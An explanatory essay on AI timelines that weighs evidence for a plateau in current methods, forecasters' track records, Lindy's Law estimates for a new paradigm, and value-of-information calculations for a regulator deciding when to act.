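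The slowdown this implied has not arrived. The record on the Epoch index rose from about 150 when Ord wrote to 174 thirteen months later, faster than in the year before. But this doesn't show that Ord was wrong about reinforcement learning. The big gains in the table above, from GPT-4o to o3, date from the period when reinforcement learning took little compute, and they fit his argument well. Testing the slope on later models would require knowing how much reinforcement learning each one received, which developers rarely publish.

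The assumption that everything else would stay the same failed. Pretraining did not stay stalled, at least at OpenAI, where the loss was dropping steeply within months. Methods also improved, although Ord's calculation holds them fixed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff who studied Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026 were sure that the acceleration there did not come from faster growth in computing power.

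Longer thinking could still account for part of the gain, though Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this. One simple check is whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete. If it does, the growth in task length depends on ever larger spending and will end when that spending stops rising.

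### What the theorems rule out

Mathematicians have proved that transformers have limits, and sceptics sometimes cite these proofs as evidence of a ceiling. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer which answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. This is because the transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps one after another.

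Some tasks that sound easy seem to need more steps than that. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the model has to say where each cup ends up. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer can do this in one pass for shuffles of every length. This ceiling on single-pass answers would be architectural in the strict sense, because more data would not help and extra layers would only make the failure start at longer shuffles.

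Reasoning models, however, use many passes to reach an answer. Every token a model writes becomes input to the next pass, so it can write down the positions of the cups after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer allowed a number of intermediate steps polynomial in the length of the input can solve exactly the problems in P, roughly those an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Tools weaken the limit further, since an agent can write a ten-line program to track the cups. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model connected to an external memory can simulate any computer.

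These positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Writing out steps also costs money, and a model can attend to only so much text at once. The theorems about limits give good reason to expect trouble when a model must answer without writing out steps, but little reason to expect AI to stop below human level, since people can't follow a shuffle of a million swaps in their heads either.

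### The sceptical case in autumn 2026

Two sceptical publications from autumn 2026 drew on more recent evidence. One is the report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing for leading models costs too much.

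The panel does not predict a plateau. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, and current methods already give models more time to reason. Its warning about data also looks less urgent given OpenAI's loss curve, which appeared later that month and showed pretraining improving at its fastest rate on record. The panel wrote that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

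Its point about money has held up better. The panel found that AI's economic impact does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, although investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms. If returns stay low, investors could cause a plateau by cutting funding, even if the architecture has not reached its limits.

The other publication is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), an essay by the futurist Ramez Naam about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each gain in AI ability leads to a further gain r times as large. If r is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − r) times the original one. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, so self-improvement adds only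 11% to 25% to the progress people would have made anyway.

METR's study of Anthropic, which came out six weeks later, is hard to reconcile with such a weak loop. It found that progress was nearly twice as fast as before and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. A one-off doubling would still be compatible with Naam's conclusion that there will be no explosion, but a second doubling caused by the first would count against it.

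Naam does not forecast a plateau either, and expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". But Naam also observes that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Money, chips and electricity cannot grow exponentially for ever, and if the loop is weak, AI will not make up for the shortfall when their growth stops. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses one of Naam's charts to argue that graphs of AI capabilities can mislead and that market indicators are a better guide. Market indicators reflect whether customers find AI useful, but they respond slowly to new abilities and would not distinguish a plateau in AI from slow adoption by companies.

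### How forecasters have done

Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. The best evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams. Among other things, they predicted the best AI scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts).

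AI did better than nearly everyone expected. The experts had put the probability of results as good as the actual ones at 21% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 44% on QuaLITY. The superforecasters had put it at 9%, 7% and 20%. Both groups were even further off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard by 2025. The experts had given that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 2%.

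These four failures are related. All four depended on how much language models would improve after 2022, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all of them wrong. They also concern performance on tests, whereas Elon Musk's prediction for 2025 was about general ability and overestimated progress. The tournament gives forecasters good reason to raise their estimates of future benchmark scores, and some reason to distrust their sense that progress must be about to slow.

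### Who has the data, and what they want

AI laboratories have the best evidence about the next year. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to results for unreleased models. They estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the following 12 months, but they were not confident. Infobae reports that their view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

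Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the material was commercially sensitive and could have helped others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump and no change in the underlying rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. A jump may never happen again, so reading the data as a jump leaves more room for a slowdown.

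Laboratories want investors to believe in continued progress. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* accuses it of using warnings about dangerous AI as advertising. METR gets most of its money from philanthropists, but it also accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and investors study its chart for signs that the boom is ending. Campaigners for a slowdown are also more persuasive when measured progress is fast. Critics of current methods have the opposite interest. LeCun's company depends on the premise that language models are the wrong path, and Marcus has staked money and his reputation on his bets.

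None of this makes any of them wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as OpenAI's admission, in an article warning about automation, that automation explains only a small part of its acceleration. Comparisons on a shared test also help. According to thezvi, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code sample and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies reaching the same level makes it less likely that the recent drop is specific to OpenAI, though Microsoft, like OpenAI, was testing its own model.

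### Stating a probability and revising it

A forecaster first needs a definition of a plateau that others can check. One option is to say that a plateau has begun if the highest score on the Epoch index rises by less than four points over some 24-month period starting between 2027 and 2030, while the index still includes tasks that the best models fail. At the 2025 pace, the score would rise by about 30 points in 24 months. This definition covers plateaus from any cause, so the probability that an architectural ceiling causes such a plateau must be lower. A ceiling could also exist at a level that AI will not reach until much later.

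The next step is to choose a starting probability. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude one, using only the number of times something has failed to happen. If no plateau began in any of the seven years from 2020 to 2026, the rule gives an 8/12 chance that none will begin in the next four years, which leaves a one in three chance that one will. The rule ignores everything specific to AI, so someone impressed by METR's work at Anthropic would start below one in three, and someone worried about funding would start above it.

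The forecaster can then use Bayes' rule to update this probability as evidence arrives. In odds form, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a plateau is coming divided by its probability if not. Suppose the forecaster judges that the record has a 40% chance of rising by less than seven points in 2027 if a plateau is coming by 2030, and a 10% chance if not. Their starting probability of one in three is equivalent to odds of 1 to 2. After such a slow year, the ratio is 40/10 = 4, the odds become 2 to 1, and the probability of a plateau doubles to 67%. After a normal or fast year, the ratio is 60/90, the odds become 1 to 3, and the probability falls only to 25%.

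The good year moves the forecast much less than the bad one because most plateaus wouldn't be visible yet in 2027, as the logistic curve illustrates. A forecaster can easily overstate the good year's effect by counting it several times. Updating separately on the Epoch index, METR's task lengths and pretraining loss, as though they were independent, would lower the probability of a plateau to 13%. The three measures mostly track the same models, so the probability should be much closer to 25%.

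## Turning the belief into a timeline

Suppose a forecaster has settled on a probability that current methods have a ceiling below AGI. To turn it into a date, they need two timelines, one for a world in which current methods are enough and one for a world in which somebody must first find a new paradigm. They then mix the two. If w is the probability that current methods are enough, the chance of AGI by a given year is

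P = w·S + (1 − w)·N

where S is the chance of AGI by that year if current methods are enough, and N is the chance if they are not. The weight w is not simply one minus the probability of a plateau, because a plateau can have other causes and a ceiling above AGI would not delay AGI at all.

### What the weights do

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, examined when a funder of safety work should spend its money. Cook mixed two AGI timelines, a short one with a median of 2027 and a longer one from the forecasting website Metaculus with a median of 2039. A footnote suggests that the short timeline could represent a world where scaling is enough to reach AGI, and the longer one a world where AGI needs harder insights. The inputs are four years old, so the table is useful only for seeing how a mixture of timelines behaves.

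| Weight on the short timeline | Median | From the 25th to the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 2025 to 2030 |
| 0.75 | 2028 | 2025 to 2034 |
| 0.5 | 2030 | 2026 to 2041 |
| 0.25 | 2033 | 2027 to 2051 |
| 0 | 2039 | 2030 to 2060 |

With equal weights, the mixture reaches 50% in 2030, because by then the short timeline is at 75% and the longer one at 25%. Averaging the two medians would give 2033 instead, so it is not a way to find the median of the mixture.

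Cutting the weight on the short timeline from 1 to 0.5 moves the median by three years, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0 moves it by nine. Someone who already leans towards a ceiling will therefore see their median change more as they change their mind. As the weight falls from 1 to 0, the 25th percentile moves by only five years, while the 75th moves by thirty. With these inputs, a belief in a ceiling affects how late AGI might come much more than how early it might come.

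That result depends on the longer timeline, in which AGI still had a 25% chance of arriving by 2030. A forecaster who thought a new paradigm would take at least twenty years would see the early percentiles move a lot too. Most people who argue about ceilings say little about this longer timeline.

### How long a new paradigm might take

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who argue that AGI is too remote to worry about because LLMs can never be AGI. Alexander accepts their premise for the sake of argument and asks how big a change they think AGI needs. LeCun expects to keep deep learning but replace LLMs, so he needs an advance about as important as the transformer, from 2017. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as big as deep learning,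 which Alexander dates to 2010.

Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. The American journalist Albert Goldman formulated it about sixty years ago, according to *Lindy’s Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025). Nine years had passed since the transformer, so Alexander expects about nine more before an equally important advance, and about sixteen more before one as important as deep learning.

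The arithmetic behind this needs only one assumption, which is that today is a random moment in the wait between one advance and the next. The fraction of the wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a years have passed, the wait will end within t more years when that fraction is at least a/(a + t), and the probability of this is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

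With a = 9, the chance that the necessary advance arrives is 3/12, or 25%, within three years, 50% within nine, and 75% within 27. There is a 10% chance that it will take more than 81 years. With a = 16, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander therefore concludes that people who believe in a ceiling should still give a 25% chance to the advance arriving within three to five years, about when people who trust LLMs expect AGI.

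The weakest part of the argument is the choice of what to count. Alexander's own list of landmarks has several other entries, and starting from each one gives a different answer.

| Last advance of the size needed | Years since then, at the end of 2026 | Chance of another by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 67% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 50% |
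| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 31% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 20% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 | 6% |

A forecaster can get almost any number from this table, depending on how fundamental they think the missing piece is, and the sceptics disagree about that. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the same difficulty about Lindy's Law in general, which is how to define the thing whose age one is measuring.

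The exact starting date matters less. Researchers were already using attention before 2017. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Counting from 2015 lowers the chance by the end of 2030 only from 31% to 27%.

A bigger problem is that the formula gives the chance of an advance as important as the transformer, and such an advance might not supply what current methods lack. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the transformer's inventors were trying to beat the best existing translation systems. Their design turned out to be good at much else. The next great invention could be just as general and still leave AI unable to learn on the job. If only half of such inventions would overcome that limit,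 the 31% chance falls to around 15%.

The formula also implies that the yearly chance of success falls as a search goes on without success, from 10% in the first year to about 5% in the tenth. Alexander thinks this is too pessimistic because, although good ideas get harder to find, the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon join them. The choice between the two views makes little difference for the next few years. A constant yearly chance with the same nine-year median gives a 27% chance of success by the end of 2030, close to the formula's 31%. By 2050, the constant yearly chance gives 84% and the formula 73%.

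### From invention to use

A new paradigm would take time to develop into AGI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and if a new paradigm took that long, one invented after 2025 could not produce AGI by the end of 2030. Alexander replies that developers spent most of those five years scaling up, which they have now done. A laboratory that believed in a new method could quickly give it the computing power it needed.

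He is probably right about the chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). But the same article explains that the transformer also benefited from other resources that already existed, including vast quantities of digital text. A method that learns from video or from a robot's experience would have the chips but not an equally convenient supply of data.

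Engineering takes time too. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) gives reasoning models as an example. Training a model on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check seems a simple idea, but by Patel's reckoning two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. If a new paradigm needs the same two years, someone must invent it by the end of 2028 for AGI to arrive by the end of 2030, and the chance of AGI by then falls from 4/13 to 2/11, or 18%.

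Alexander also argues, without using Lindy's Law, that laboratories have little reason to risk trying new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume where it left off. OpenAI's experience between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 supports him, because pretraining loss hardly moved but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept abilities rising. However, those methods built on the existing models. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader cites the researcher Steven Byrnes's view that a continually learning system must be trained that way from the start. Another reader thinks the obstacle is practicality and cost. If Byrnes is right, developers would have to repeat much of the work that went into today's models, and the interruption would last longer than a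 few months.

### When a ceiling matters to the forecast

These uncertainties can be put into one small calculation. Let p be the chance that current methods have a ceiling below AGI, so that p = 1 − w. Suppose AGI has a 0.6 chance of arriving by the end of 2030 without a ceiling, and a chance q with one. The total is

0.6(1 − p) + pq

| Value of q | Total if p = 0.1 | Total if p = 0.5 | Total if p = 0.9 |
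|---|---|---|---|
| 4/13, the formula with no delay after invention | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2/11, the formula with a two-year delay | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.325 | 0.105 |

With q at 4/13, someone who is 90% sure of a ceiling should still give AGI a one in three chance by the end of 2030. With q at 0.05, they should give it about one in ten. The same change in q barely affects the forecast of someone who is 90% sure there is no ceiling. Each change in p changes the total by 0.6 − q times as much, so a ceiling would not affect the forecast if people could get round it as quickly as they could reach AGI without one.

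The best reason for a high q is that AI might find the way round by itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that once AI has fully automated AI research, limitations such as needing too much data will "melt away relatively quickly". Patel adds that laboratories mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains better models, which they can measure. He also says that AI is already very good at combining known ideas when it can check the result. The story about the transformer fits this well, since the pieces were available before anyone combined them.

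Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes the opposite view. He agrees that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, which will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". A forecaster should choose q with a particular ceiling in mind, because the ceiling affects how much AI can help find the new paradigm. If AI stops improving when it is an excellent programmer with few good research ideas, people will still have to come up with the paradigm. If it stops just short of AGI, it could do most of the searching.

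### Why the yearly chance may fall after 2030

A timeline also needs an estimate of how the yearly probability changes after 2030. Patel argued in June 2025 that it was "either this decade or bust", but immediately softened this to a lower probability per year after 2030. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year. He thought this could not continue past 2030, because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that anyone could spend on training. Progress would then have to come mainly from better algorithms, and the easiest improvements would already have been made.

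The growth has to end because it would become too expensive. If a leading training run costs $500 million in 2026 and the cost triples every year, it reaches about $40 billion in 2030 and $30 trillion in 2036, around a quarter of the world's annual output. Cheaper chips would postpone the end only briefly. Better algorithms may not make up for the slower growth in computing power either, because researchers find them by running experiments, which also need computing power.

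The slowdown in computing can change a timeline a lot even if it doesn't affect the forecast through 2030. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 12% chance in each year from 2027 to 2030, which compounds to 40%. One keeps the yearly chance at 12% and gets a median in 2032 and a 75th percentile in 2037. The other lowers it to 3% from 2031 because of the slowdown, and gets a median at the end of 2036 and a 75th percentile in 2059. They agree about the four years through 2030, but people who compare only their medians will think that one of them is more sceptical about today's AI.

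Doubt about a ceiling has a similar effect, even if computing power keeps growing. In Cook's table, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 75% on the short timeline and 25% on the longer one. If a forecaster gives the two timelines equal weight and 2030 passes without AGI, Bayes' rule cuts the weight on the short timeline from one half to one quarter. The forecaster then expects slower progress simply because AGI has not arrived.

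Whether the slowdown matters depends on how much AI can improve without more chips. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this as the main disagreement in the November debate with Kokotajlo. In a "software-only singularity", AI systems use a fixed pool of computing power more and more efficiently to improve themselves, and might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. If Kokotajlo is right, the limits on chips will arrive too late for long timelines to hold.

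### What forecasters now expect

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because they are about different things. The broadest survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose spring results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a much earlier date, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The AI Futures Project published new forecasts that month in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

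| Forecaster, in 2026 | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, a median of 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Legg, November | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | More than 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
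| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel, November | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

LEAP's median of 2050 applies only if the panel recognises AGI before 2100. Experts give that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of it happening by 2050 is about 40%. That chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the published percentiles. The 2050 date is when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system is built. The experts also disagree a lot, which a single median doesn't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about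 half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

There are good reasons to think the panel underestimates the speed of AI progress. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened in 2026. In the spring survey, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute itself points out that METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it somewhat, and company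 leaders had slightly overestimated it.

This doesn't establish that 2027 is right. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report on Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model gave a probability below 4% to AI speeding up progress as much as they think the report implies. A surprise that big is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but also to trust the model less. One of their new estimates uses the same model and keeps only the runs that match METR's figure. Their simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, and they put the arrival of an AI that could replace a company's human researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

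thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it managing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That is the best evidence for a later date, because a company can automate its research only if AI copes with the messy parts.

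Patel's change of mind shows why it helps to keep p and q separate. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person does by 2032, and he told the Limitless Podcast that year that AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In his answers to objections, he still said that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he had become convinced that AI would soon do AI research well enough to fix this. His p may have hardly changed, while his q rose a great deal.

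Erdil has also shortened his timeline. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI would take another three decades, and his median for full automation is now 2040. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Sceptics have long said that current methods will struggle with unfamiliar games and household chores. If he is right and the systems are still transformers, forecasters should lower p. If it takes a different architecture, they should raise q, because somebody will have found one within a year.

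## Calculating what the knowledge is worth

Forecasters could spend years narrowing their estimates of AI timelines without changing what a regulator does. Whether better knowledge of AI's limits is worth paying for depends on which options the regulator has and how badly each could turn out. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised methods for calculating the value of information in the 1960s.

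The value of perfect information is the expected loss from the best choice someone can make now, minus their expected loss if they learn the truth before choosing. *Value of Information* uses losses, while *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health* uses benefits, which reverses the order of subtraction. In the guide's example, a health policy is worth adopting only if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes. Learning the exact number helps only if it might fall on the other side of 500 from the current estimate.

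### One regulator with two options

Imagine a regulator who can introduce a rule for leading AI developers this year or wait until 2030. The losses in the table are invented.

| Choice | Loss if progress stops | Loss if progress continues |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 30 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |

Acting costs 10 if progress stops, because companies have to comply with an unnecessary rule. If progress continues, the rule prevents most but not all of the harm.

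Let p now be the probability of a plateau before 2030, whatever its cause. Acting has an expected loss of 10p + 30(1 − p), or 30 − 20p. Waiting has an expected loss of 100(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.875, so the regulator should act unless they are at least 87.5% sure of a plateau.

A regulator who learned the truth first would wait if a plateau was coming and lose nothing, or act if it wasn't and lose 30. Their expected loss would be 30(1 − p). When p is below 0.875, the value of perfect information is therefore

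(30 − 20p) − 30(1 − p) = 10p

This value is 2 at p = 0.2, 5 at p = 0.5 and 8.75 at p = 0.875. Above 0.875, a regulator who didn't know the truth would wait, so the value becomes 70(1 − p), which is 3.5 at p = 0.95. A regulator who thinks a plateau has a 50% chance is maximally uncertain, but would gain less from learning the truth than one who is 87.5% sure, because 87.5% is the point at which the regulator would switch to waiting.

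The value would be zero if waiting led to a loss of 15 even when progress stopped, for instance because existing systems also do harm. Acting would then be better whether or not progress stopped, so knowing which would happen could not change the choice.

### Paying for an imperfect answer

No one can tell the regulator for certain whether a plateau is coming, but a panel of analysts might offer an opinion. Suppose the panel predicts a plateau 80% of the time when one is coming and 30% of the time when one isn't.

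At p = 0.875 there is a 0.7 chance that a plateau is coming and the panel predicts it, and a 0.0375 chance that the panel predicts one wrongly. After a prediction of a plateau, the regulator's probability rises to about 0.95 and they wait. After a prediction of continued progress, it falls to 0.67 and they act. The expected loss with the panel's help is

100 × 0.0375 + 10 × 0.175 + 30 × 0.0875 = 8.125

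The panel lowers the expected loss from 12.5 to 8.125, so it is worth 4.375, half as much as perfect information. If one unit of loss is $10 million, the regulator should pay up to $43.75 million for the panel's opinion.

The same panel is worth nothing at p = 0.5, because even a prediction of a plateau would raise the regulator's probability of one only to 0.73, and they would still act. With these losses, the panel is worth paying only if p is already between about 0.72 and 0.96.

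The same thing can happen with free evidence. The forecaster who starts with a one in three chance of a plateau would move to 67% after a slow 2027 and to 25% after a normal or fast one. Those numbers are far apart, but both are well below 87.5%, so a regulator who relied on this forecaster would act whatever happened in 2027.

Late answers are also worth less. Suppose the regulator has to wait for the answer, and the delay raises the loss from acting to 40 if progress continues. At p = 0.5, waiting for a perfect answer has an expected loss of 0.5 × 40 = 20, the same as acting immediately, so the answer is worth nothing.

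### Adding a way to prepare

Regulators usually have more than two options. This one could also prepare by drafting the rule and hiring inspectors, so that the rule can take effect quickly. If preparing costs 2 when progress stops and 35 when it continues, then preparing is the best choice whenever p is between about 0.38 and 0.97.

At p = 0.875, preparing has an expected loss of 6.125, so the value of perfect information drops from 8.75 to 2.375. The panel becomes worthless because the regulator would prepare regardless of what the panel predicted.

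| Probability of a plateau | Perfect information, two options | Panel, two options | Perfect information, three options | Panel, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.875 | 8.75 | 4.375 | 2.375 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 2.15 | 0.55 |

At p = 0.875, being able to prepare reduces the expected loss by 6.375, which is more than the panel could save. A regulator in that position with a limited budget should therefore fund the ability to move quickly before it funds forecasts.

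An extra option can also make imperfect information more valuable. At p = 0.5, the panel was worth nothing when the regulator could only act or wait, but it is worth 0.95 once the regulator can use its prediction to choose between acting and preparing. Watching AI progress in 2027 becomes useful for the same reason. A regulator who starts with a probability of one in three would switch from acting to preparing after a slow year, and being able to switch is worth about 0.73 if waiting a year has no downside.

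### What a wrong belief costs

A wrong belief does harm only if it leads to a worse choice. The harm is the extra expected loss from that choice, calculated with the probability that the evidence supports.

In the earlier choice between acting and waiting, a regulator who believes the probability is 0.95 when the evidence warrants 0.5 will wait. Waiting has an expected loss of 50, while acting would have had one of 20, so the mistake adds 30 to the expected loss. If the regulator instead believes 0.1 when the evidence warrants 0.95, they will act, with an expected loss of 11, when waiting would have had one of 5. This mistake adds only 6, even though the belief is much further from the probability the evidence warrants.

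In general, a mistaken belief causes a loss only if it leads to the wrong choice, and the loss is then 80 times the difference between the warranted probability and 0.875. A regulator who believes 0.1 when the evidence warrants 0.8 is badly wrong about AI but still right to act, because both probabilities are below 0.875.

In this example, falsely believing in a plateau is the worse error only because of the losses I chose for the table.

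If the loss from acting needlessly is 50 instead of 10, perhaps because the rule drives away investment and is hard to repeal, and the other numbers stay the same, the regulator should act only if p is below about 0.58. Believing p is 0.95 when 0.5 is warranted then adds 10 to the expected loss, and believing it is 0.1 when 0.95 is warranted adds 44. The two errors add the same amount when the loss from needless action is about 27.

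The loss from a mistaken belief also depends on the available options. With the original losses and the option to prepare, a regulator who believes 0.95 when 0.5 is warranted will prepare. That is also the best choice at 0.5, so the mistake adds nothing to the expected loss. A regulator who believes 0.1 when 0.95 is warranted still acts, which adds 7.35 to the expected loss.

These values are averages over possible outcomes, so a single outcome can be misleading. Suppose a plateau occurs. A regulator who waited because they were certain of it without good reason would lose nothing, but only by luck, while a more careful regulator who acted would lose 10.

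### Which answers would change estimates of extinction risk

Researchers have rarely measured losses like these, but they have measured how much learning the answer to a question would change people's beliefs. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. It asked them for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

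Eight superforecasters made forecasts on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The team then chose a small set for a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts each answered a few randomly chosen questions, so only four to six experts rated each question.

The score for a question is the share of someone's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. The study measures uncertainty by entropy, H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. Let c be the chance that the event happens, u the person's current estimate of extinction, and u₁ and u₀ their estimates if the event does or does not happen. The score is

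[H(u) − c·H(u₁) − (1 − c)·H(u₀)] / H(u)

The table compares questions about harm, progress and alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

| Event | Subject | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response is ineffective | Harm | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Harm | 3.55% | 1.26% |
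| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Progress | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | Progress | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own by 2030 | Progress | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Alignment | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters would learn more from harms than from most signs of progress. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments which mainly track capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals as guides to extinction risk. The experts' scores support this only weakly. The question they scored highest was about alignment, but they expected to learn more from human-machine parity than from AI shutting people out of services.

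In a sample this small, one person can account for a high score. One superforecaster thought there was a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of services, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That person's score for the question was 25%, which raised the average to 3.55%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions within either group. But they found that their questions about events by 2030 scored nine times as high on average as popular ones from forecasting websites.

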